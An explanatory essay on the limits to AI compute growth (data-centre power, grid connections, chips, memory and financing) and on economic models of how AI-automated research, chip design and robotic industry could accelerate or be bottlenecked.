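A human brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, while training Grok 4 took about 310,000 megawatt-hours. But a company can copy a trained model at almost no cost. Divided among a million copies, Grok 4's training energy comes to 0.31 megawatt-hours per copy, less than a tenth of what a brain uses in those 20 years.

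## How fast the supply of power, chips and money can grow

More efficient chips raise a site's output without more electricity, but companies have also been adding power quickly. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours that year, an average of 18 gigawatts. The average is lower than the year-end capacity because capacity grew during the year and sites rarely run at full power.

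### The largest sites

Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. The record for power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3 times a year, in Epoch AI's companion analysis. Dividing one by the other gives the improvement in computation per watt:

3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.43

Computing capacity per megawatt grew 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI found for chips alone. Two record-holding sites show about the same growth. In February 2025, xAI's Colossus 1 had the computing capacity of about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips on 278 megawatts, or 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Colossus 2, which took the record about 16 months later, has 1.1 million on 946 megawatts, or 1,175 per megawatt. The close match is partly luck. When Epoch AI simulated the errors in its data, the growth in computing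 capacity ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, which is consistent with anything from no efficiency gain to more than a doubling each year.

The computing capacity of the largest site does not grow smoothly. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion would then raise the record to 3.7 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2028, returning it to the trend.

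Planned data centers fall short of the past trend in power capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the record as 1,037 megawatts, at a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the record had kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2, it would be over 4,000 megawatts by then. Epoch AI lists only sites already under construction, so a fast project started soon could narrow the gap. Newer chips also make up for some of the shortfall. Hyperion would have 3.3 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2 on 1.7 times the power.

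The largest site matters most for training, since a company can serve its users from many smaller ones. Conditions in the United States matter most for the total supply, because the country had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The same report estimates that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than the New Carlisle site.

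### Grid connections and new power plants

A grid has to meet demand even in its worst hours, so planners credit each power plant only with what it can reliably supply at those times. Solar farms get little credit because they all stop producing at about the same time. Batteries get less credit as more of them join the grid, because the first ones already cover the brief shortages.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) wrote *US Grid Constraints* for SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of data centre construction. They expect the US to add about 15 gigawatts of reliable capacity a year, rising to over 20 by 2030. New data centres alone would need 21 gigawatts in 2026 and 84 gigawatts a year by 2030. On these figures, the grid's spare capacity runs out by 2027. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern US, is already 6.5 gigawatts short of its reserve target for 2027–28.

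Power companies can't increase supply quickly. The wait for gas turbines and large transformers has grown from about 18 months to three or four years, so a new gas plant takes at least four years. NYU Development Research Institute's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts the wait for transformers at four to five years. A finished plant also needs permission to connect to the grid. The median wait for a connection was less than 20 months in 2005 and later rose to 55 months, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. Since 2020, developers in PJM's area have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of projects that already had signed connection agreements, mostly because of permits, supply delays or financing.

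Solar farms and batteries are quicker to build. Energy Central reports that US utilities plan to add 110 gigawatts of solar and 63 gigawatts of storage through 2028, compared with 25 gigawatts of gas. These are rated capacities, however, and SemiAnalysis estimates that solar and storage will supply far less when the grid is short of power.

### The dispute over power

In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint on AI's growth. In December 2025, its researchers argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The industry reports multi-year waits to connect to the grid, but these limit AI only if companies have no other way to get power.

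AI companies can afford expensive power because electricity is a small part of what a site costs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates the site's capital cost at $35.8 billion. If cooling and other overheads add 40% to the 946 megawatts its computing equipment uses, that is about $27 billion per gigawatt. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a constant gigawatt of electricity costs $0.9 billion a year, or $4.4 billion over five years. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore add only about 14% to the cost of building a site and powering it for five years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt can earn Anthropic tens of billions of dollars a year, so a year's delay costs far more than expensive power.

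Data centres could instead use the grid only when it has power to spare. A Duke study described by the Council on Foreign Relations found that the US could connect about 100 gigawatts of new data centres in the near term, without new power plants or power lines, if they could cut their annual electricity use by 0.5%. That equals switching off completely for 44 hours a year. The SemiAnalysis researchers find almost no spare capacity because they count only what is available at peak demand, while the Duke study counts capacity that is unused at other times.

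The Duke estimate is therefore useful only if AI companies will accept interruptions. Some already accept more downtime than the estimate requires. At many of the AI data centres it builds for itself, Meta aims for 99% uptime, which allows 88 hours offline a year. But power cuts to relieve the grid would add to the downtime from a site's own failures, and a flexible data centre still needs a transformer.

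### Generating power on site

A data centre can also have its own generators, called behind-the-meter power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect these generators to provide more than 40 gigawatts by 2028 and to supply well over half of new US data centres from that year. For Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Other companies use fuel cells and piston engines, which they can install faster than a conventional gas plant. SemiAnalysis reports that new suppliers overcame the turbine shortage more easily than many had feared.

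Tim Hade of Voltus thinks the 40-gigawatt timeline is a fantasy, according to Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate*. He expects flexible demand to matter more over the next three to five years. Both sides have a commercial interest, since SemiAnalysis sells research about on-site power and Voltus sells flexible-demand services. Even the companies pushing hardest for off-grid sites say they eventually want a grid connection.

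On-site generation also creates new dependencies. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a New Mexico campus planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. Oracle first applied to run it on gas turbines, but the state doubted that their emissions would stay under the limit for simpler permits. In March 2026, the state also refused to let the campus's planned gas pipeline cross state land. Oracle switched to fuel cells in April, but they needed gas from the same pipeline, which federal regulators put under full review in May.

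SemiAnalysis now expects the campus to get its first power in 2029, while Oracle had told investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI's November ranking, in which the campus is one of the three largest sites, still lists it for completion in 2028, at 1,750 megawatts. If SemiAnalysis is right, the campus is running at least a year late.

A company that can't get enough power in one place could spread training over several. In October 2025, Epoch AI described a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run split across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would need about 0.8 gigawatts, less than New Carlisle has today. The sites would need fast links to exchange results during training. Epoch AI expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, and companies have so far trained across campuses only on a smaller scale than the leading runs.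 Splitting a run doesn't reduce the total power it needs.

### Construction delays and local opposition

Sightline Climate, a research company, estimated that only 5 of the 12 gigawatts of US data centre capacity expected in 2026 were under construction. This led to reports that half of the capacity planned for that year faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute this. They counted more than 5 gigawatts under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. They say the estimate gave too much weight to speculative projects that had announced unrealistic dates. Over the previous six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for the large cloud companies' own sites and by less than 5% for leased ones.

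A stable forecast doesn't prove that the sites will open on time, but other evidence supports the view that many announcements were never realistic. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts and that half of those built will reach their planned power, so only 25% of the planned power will be used. That share may be too low, because a site that misses its target can still use some of the power. In Texas, the grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts in April 2026, nearly five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis classes 311 gigawatts of those requests as phantom data centre demand.

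Projects that have customers and funding also fall behind schedule. DataOne planned to build the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius in four months. SemiAnalysis estimates from satellite images that it took 10 or 11 months, which is still very fast. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, but a site of that kind more typically takes one to two years, and the full process from buying the land can take over four years.

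By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills to freeze data centre construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that proposed freezes had little effect on capacity due in 2026, because most of the places considering one had few projects or only early-stage ones. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, but the state had under 5 megawatts planned. Opposition has more effect when it delays a permit that an advanced project needs, as in New Mexico. It could also have a larger effect on sites due later, since developers may withdraw a proposal before a vote and start again elsewhere.

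### Chips and memory

Chip factories take as long to build as power plants. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that adding equipment to an existing factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months for delivery. A new factory for advanced chips takes four to five years. TSMC, the main manufacturer, made 1 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Epoch AI thought existing factories might no longer be enough once a single company invested around $300 billion in compute.

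AI chips also need fast memory, which comes from different factories. On Li and Bye's figures, the memory due to ship from 2025 to 2027 is enough for about 33 million GB300s. Those chips would need about 110 gigawatts, based on Nvidia's rating of up to 1,400 watts each and Epoch AI's figures for the overheads of the rest of the site.

Planned power comes to somewhat less. If US additions grow steadily from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030, they will total about 50 gigawatts over 2026 and 2027. Adding these to the world's 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 gives about 80. The comparison is too rough to show whether memory or power will run out first, because it leaves out new sites in other countries and the US forecast includes data centres that don't run AI. A shortage of either would leave some of the other unused.

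### Money

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. From then on, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use savings to keep building at that rate.

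In August 2026, Epoch AI examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading AI companies. Financing looks harder in the longer term. At Colossus 2's cost of $27 billion per gigawatt, the 21 gigawatts SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2026 would cost about $570 billion, and the 84 gigawatts it forecasts for 2030 about $2.3 trillion. Data centres without AI chips cost less, but only a large increase in revenue could support spending on that scale for long.

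In its 2025 essay on lead times, Epoch AI argued that uncertainty about revenue would slow investment before investors ran out of money. Investors prefer to expand in steps and check the returns from each before paying for the next. Larger steps take longer, because a company can rent a few thousand chips right away but may have to wait years for a new power plant or chip factory. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it.

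OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moved the date to about 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would explain less than two of the roughly five years of delay. The rest comes from assuming that investors pause at each step and that these waits add up. The delay shrinks if investors commit money before seeing the returns, as they may when they fear falling behind.

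### Which limit binds now

A constraint binds if easing it alone would increase the supply of compute. Usage caps and rising prices for rented chips show that compute is scarce, but not whether chips or power are in short supply. Idle resources help identify which. Chips in storage point to a shortage of powered buildings, while empty powered buildings point to a shortage of chips. If both are available and companies still cancel orders, the limit is money or demand.

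Public data on idle chips and buildings are poor, so the best available evidence of what limits growth is what buyers will pay to avoid waiting. In the US, they pay 10–15% of the price in advance to hold a place in the queue for on-site power equipment. Some utilities require large deposits or a promise to pay for electricity whether the data centre uses it or not. Companies that sell land with a grid connection are doing well. This suggests that the tightest limit on large US sites is getting power at a particular place and date, though that is not necessarily the tightest limit on the world's total supply of compute.

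| What a developer needs | Typical wait, years | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips | 0.5 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| A large data centre | 1–2 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| More equipment in an existing chip factory | 2 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| A gas turbine or large transformer | 3–4 | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026 |
| A new gas plant | 4 or more | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026 |
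| A new chip factory | 4–5 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| A grid connection in some large US cities | 7–10 | Knuhtsen and colleagues, 2026 |

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the wait for a very large power plant at two to three years, partly because it expected AI companies' demand to overcome the usual obstacles. A year later, SemiAnalysis estimated at least four years. The longer estimate supports the concern about the grid, but companies have found ways around the grid, and the largest sites have kept growing. So far, the power shortage has mainly affected where companies build, how they generate electricity and how long they wait.

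If on-site generation grows as fast as SemiAnalysis expects, chips or memory could become a tighter limit than power. In *Navigating US data center energy demand*, Levitt and Giuffre also expect demand to exceed what the grid can supply, though it won't necessarily go unmet. Either way, given the longest waits in the table, orders placed in 2026 will determine much of the supply around 2030.

### What slower growth would do to AI forecasts

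Forecasts that extend METR's time-horizon trend assume that whatever drove the trend will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what would happen if compute grew more slowly. Their first equation is

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. A × C is effective compute, and F is an unknown function that converts it into a time horizon. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

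dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A higher λ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find faster as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If E grows steadily, A ends up growing at the rate that keeps this ratio constant:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

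The time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if F is a power law, so that the time horizon grows as some power γ of effective compute. If training and experiments both grow at the same rate g as total research compute, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Compute lengthens the time horizon in two ways, through larger training runs and through the experiments that improve algorithms. With the paper's values of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, ten times as much compute for both makes the time horizon nearly eight times as long.

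### How long the delays could be

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projection from 2025, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that the amount of computation each dollar buys would keep growing as before. In the model, a time horizon of one month arrives in 2033, four years later than under the old trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

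A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, both doubling every seven months. After two years, compute starts growing half as fast, so each doubling takes 14 months.

| Horizon, in working time | Delay at 50% success, months | Delay at 80% success, months |
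|---|---|---|
| One week | 6 | 23 |
| One month | 21 | 37 |
| One year | 46 | 62 |

Once the slowdown starts, all remaining progress takes twice as long, so the delay equals the time it would have taken on the old trend.

### How far to trust the model

The power law has some experimental support. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in the same family share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute along roughly straight lines, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each set of results. Adjusting for how well each model balanced its size and training data raised this to 95%.

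But these are only two families, and most of their time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. The lines also flattened slightly at the top. If the returns to compute are diminishing, the delays get longer. In a version of the model that allows for this, the one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

The causal claim requires the stronger assumption that experiments are the only limit on algorithmic progress. We can't tell from two quantities that have both grown steadily how one would respond if the other slowed. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. When Whitfill and colleagues did so, halving the growth of compute still slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

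Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year. If that pace held regardless of compute, and annual growth in training compute fell from fourfold to twofold, growth in the time horizon would slow by only about a quarter. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat, but that companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

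The model also leaves out inference compute, which lengthened time horizons considerably in AISI's cyber tests. A company whose training compute grew more slowly could still lengthen its agents' time horizons by using more inference compute on each task, but this would need the same scarce chips and power as training.

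## Whether AI progress can replace or produce more compute

A shortage of compute would hold AI back less if AI could do more with the same chips or help make more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops that could do this. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and training data, so the same chips produce a better model or run more copies of it. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips that existing factories can make. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips. Even without robots, revenue from AI can expand chip production by paying people to build factories and power plants.

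| Loop | Physical inputs | Main delay | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Chips already installed | About 3 months to train a new model | 10^13 times |
| Chip technology | Existing chip factories | Many months to make enough of the new chips | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | New factories, power plants, robots and raw materials | Years to build a factory | 10^5 times |

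The last column gives very rough estimates of how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. The estimate for chip technology far exceeds the 207-fold gain that Ho and colleagues thought CMOS could reach, so achieving it would require replacing CMOS or using far more electricity.

Davidson and his co-authors also estimate the chance that progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the work in a loop. They put it at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. They expect AI to take over software research first, because that work is entirely digital and AI companies can collect training data from their own staff.

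### Accelerating research on fixed hardware

Suppose an AI system can do everything a human AI researcher does. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many copies, the number of researchers doubles without any new hardware. But ideas get harder to find, so the next improvement takes more work. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

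In the previous section's equation for algorithmic progress, r is λ/β. If λ is 1 and the number of AI researchers grows in line with efficiency, the time each doubling takes, as a multiple of the time the last one took, is

2^(1/r − 1)

The table starts from a first doubling that takes six months, which is close to the recent pace.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
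|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.9, the tenth doubling would take less than ten days, but training a new model takes about three months. From the fourth doubling on, progress would therefore be slower than the table shows, unless developers shortened their training runs or found improvements that don't require training a new model.

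Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Davidson and colleagues use 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Whitfill and colleagues use about 0.95 for OpenAI. All of these estimates come from years when companies were adding both researchers and chips, so they can't show directly what would happen if only the number of researchers grew.

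### The limit that experiments impose

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes compute. If a company has a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips, each researcher can run a thousandth as many experiments. More careful thought may make up for some of the lost experiments, but people disagree about how many.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that keeps its costs down will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. The usual formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

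research speed = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is research compute and L is research labour, both relative to today's levels, and a is the weight on compute. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a).

Suppose both weights are one half and compute stays at K = 1. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers grows. The speed can then never exceed

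(1/2)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would at most double the speed of research (2^1). At five sixths, or about 0.83, they would multiply it by at most 32 (2^5).

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
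| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | no limit |

The elasticity makes only a modest difference with ten times as many researchers. With a million times as many, research could run at anything from twice to 250,000 times its present speed, depending on the elasticity. People who disagree only about its value can therefore expect very different futures, and small increases in staff would provide little evidence about who is right.

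The ceiling also depends on the weights on compute and labour. In a company that spends its money efficiently, the weight on compute equals compute's share of research spending. Whitfill and colleagues put OpenAI's labour share at about two thirds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about one third of the cost of training models. At an elasticity of 0.83, the ceiling is 243 times if labour's share is two thirds and 7.6 times if it is one third.

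Fixed compute slows research even at an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, where it sets no ceiling. If labour's share is two thirds, doubling the number of researchers raises total research effort by only 59%. Progress then accelerates only if r, measured per doubling of all research inputs together, is above 1.5.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of staff H, their wage w, the research compute K and its price p. The elasticity is the slope in

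ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used much more of it per employee. The slope of this relationship was 2.58, which means compute and labour are strong substitutes.

FLOPs may be the wrong unit, however. If an idea has to work at the scale of the largest models, researchers need experiments close to that scale, and these take more compute with every generation. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

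The two versions give different results because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute throughout. When buyers spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper, they are using it in place of something else, but when they do so as it gets more expensive, they probably have no good alternative.

The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. There are only 27 observations, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value every year, although the second version is supposed to measure their effect. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second version's result could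 be badly wrong.

The first version's result is also uncertain. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the regression should leave the slope unchanged, but the slope disappears. In one robustness check, a different way of calculating compute prices lowered the elasticity to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this as qualitatively similar, but it moves the estimate from above 1 to below 1. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would impose a ceiling of about 325 times.

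In Whitfill and Wu's theory, explosive growth on fixed hardware requires only high enough research returns if the elasticity is above 1, and the estimates of r leave that possibility open. If the elasticity is below 1, explosive growth requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider implausible. A ceiling of 325 times would still allow a very large acceleration before growth slowed.

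### The case for a weak bottleneck

Epoch AI had pointed to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to research labour and compute, with equal weights on each, AI research could reach only about six times its present speed without more compute. In his response, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson expects an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 for AI research.

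He argues that such figures are weak evidence about AI research because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while AI could multiply research labour by many powers of ten. They also count additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company.

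Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, because companies find ways of working that use more of the plentiful input. Factories may take decades to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make each one more efficient. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

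One objection is that near-frontier experiments don't become more plentiful in this way, because the frontier moves too. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithms kept improving. The growing number of researchers may have made up for the lost experiments, but that would show that labour can replace some of them.

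Small experiments may still be a poor guide to large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for pre-training improved 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If the best algorithms help only in large training runs, AI researchers could discover many that fixed hardware is too small to benefit from. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the gap could instead have arisen because developers expected compute to keep growing and so looked for algorithms suited to large runs. With fixed hardware, they might have searched for different ones.

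Davidson's other main argument is that a ceiling below about 10 times is implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, given how much an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could do. He formed this judgement partly by talking to AI researchers, and someone who expects a stronger bottleneck can reject it.

He concludes that there is a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will at some point rise 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. At the recent pace of 3.5-fold a year, algorithmic progress would take about nine years to produce the same increase.

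### How strong the software loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing an elasticity. They ask how much a more capable model raises research productivity today, with the existing bottlenecks in place. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration, with no growth in staff or compute, if

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

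They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is about 6.5, which means a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 ECI points. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, so each additional point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

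To see how close AI is to this, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI tools helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. That gives

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point. Taking the model literally, one extra point leads to about 0.56 of a further point, which leads to another 0.32, and so on until the total reaches about 2.3. The loop speeds progress up, but it fades without growth in other inputs.

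Changing one assumption can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list a newer Epoch AI estimate of 10 times. At that rate, if research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. But they also think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high. If the gain were twofold, productivity would have risen by only 4% per point, too little to meet either threshold.

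The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the effect has probably been growing. If AI made researchers 1.5 times as productive after the first 10 points and four times as productive after all 16, each of the last six points would have added about 18%, which is above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. If two steps in a model's computation use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law limits the total efficiency gain to a factor of two. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging apples. The agent may work very quickly at first and then run out of improvements it can make.

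Tasks that only people can do would have a similar effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. More efficient AI does more work on the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that need people. The model leaves out experimental compute, so its results would not reflect a shortage of chips even if AI could do every task.

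### What AI laboratories report about their own research

Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from the companies that develop AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write entire files. Cunningham et al. and *RSI Is the New AGI* collect several of the figures. The companies themselves measured everything in this table except the last row.

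| Measure | Reported change | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times, from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of the company's code that Claude writes | From under 5% to 80% | Anthropic |
| Staff's estimate of their productivity with AI | About 4 times | Anthropic |
| Share of research compute used to run coding agents | 100 times in six months | OpenAI |
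| Technical workers' estimates of their productivity with AI | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |

Writing eight times as much code doesn't mean making discoveries eight times as fast, because AI tends to write longer code and engineers still have to choose what to build and wait for experiments. OpenAI's figure measures how much the company uses its agents, and it may have started from a very small base. According to Willison (2026), an OpenAI chart shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, compared with October's $2,400. This spending shows that the company values the agents, but it doesn't measure how much faster its research goes.

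Anthropic has also tested research judgement more directly, by comparing its models' choices of what to do next with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's choices were better in 64% of cases in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. A better choice at one step could save a great deal of compute. Anthropic designed and ran this test too.

The best outside evidence, METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, is less impressive. Even the best agents were good value only for small improvements. The Decoder reports that contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and that most of the human time went into ideas that didn't work. The agents started from step 78, when the easy improvements were probably gone. The speedrun is also one narrow task, so agents could contribute more to other parts of a laboratory's work.

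### Better chips from existing factories

If compute for experiments limits the software loop, better chips ease that limit directly. But a new chip design adds little capacity until factories have made many of the chips. Davidson and colleagues say production can begin within weeks, but estimate that making as many chips as already exist would take about a year.

Suppose the new design is twice as fast. After that year, total capacity is three times its starting level, compared with twice if the factories had kept making the old design. Doubling the chip's speed has therefore added only 50% to total capacity. The gap closes as new chips replace old ones, if suppliers can also make enough fast memory for them.

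Historically, each doubling of inputs to chip research came with about five doublings of the computation a dollar buys, which is a very high return. Davidson and colleagues expect lower returns from AI, because it would supply only the thinking and because chips are getting closer to physical limits. Chip research is also harder to automate than software work, because it needs physical experiments and because specialists pass much of their knowledge to each other without writing it down.

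### Machines that build machines

Forethought's argument for the chip production loop starts from robots that can build more robots and everything those robots need. Twice as many robots can build twice as much, so growth continues at a steady rate even if the technology never improves. Any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate. Scarce materials slow growth, but Davidson and his co-authors note that innovation has more than made up for this in the past.

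Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an economy could grow, assuming AI that can do all the work people do, including operating robots, but no new technology. He uses American government data on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and on the buildings and equipment each industry had. From this, he calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand by reinvesting its output.

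| Case | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested | about 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | close to 2 years |
| Electricity supply, starting from today's economy | about 4 years, then another 2 |

The electricity figures are the most relevant to AI over the next few years. They are slower because today's economy has few robots and few of the machines needed to make more. Electricity generation is also a large industry that needs a lot of equipment to expand.

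One objection is that robots and AI chips might cost much more than Binder expects. He finds that even a tenfold increase in their cost would barely change the growth rate, because they make up a small part of total output. Another is that some work may always need people. If one task in 20 does, the existing workforce could support 20 times as much production by doing only those tasks, which allows just over four doublings. Raw materials also matter less than one might expect, since mining is about 1% of output.

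Regulation is a stronger objection. Binder argues that profits would draw construction to whichever states or countries allowed it, so restrictions would delay growth without stopping it. That may be true over decades, but a delay of several years in permits or grid connections could cancel several doublings. The calculation also applies only once AI can do all human work, and Binder says current systems are not close to that.

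Automated industry might also not make AI compute grow faster than it does now. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, which is faster than an economy that doubles every year. AI can outgrow the rest of the economy for now because it takes a rising share of money, power and factory output. The industrial loop would matter most once that share can't rise much further, because AI could then grow only about as fast as the economy, or as fast as chips and software improve.

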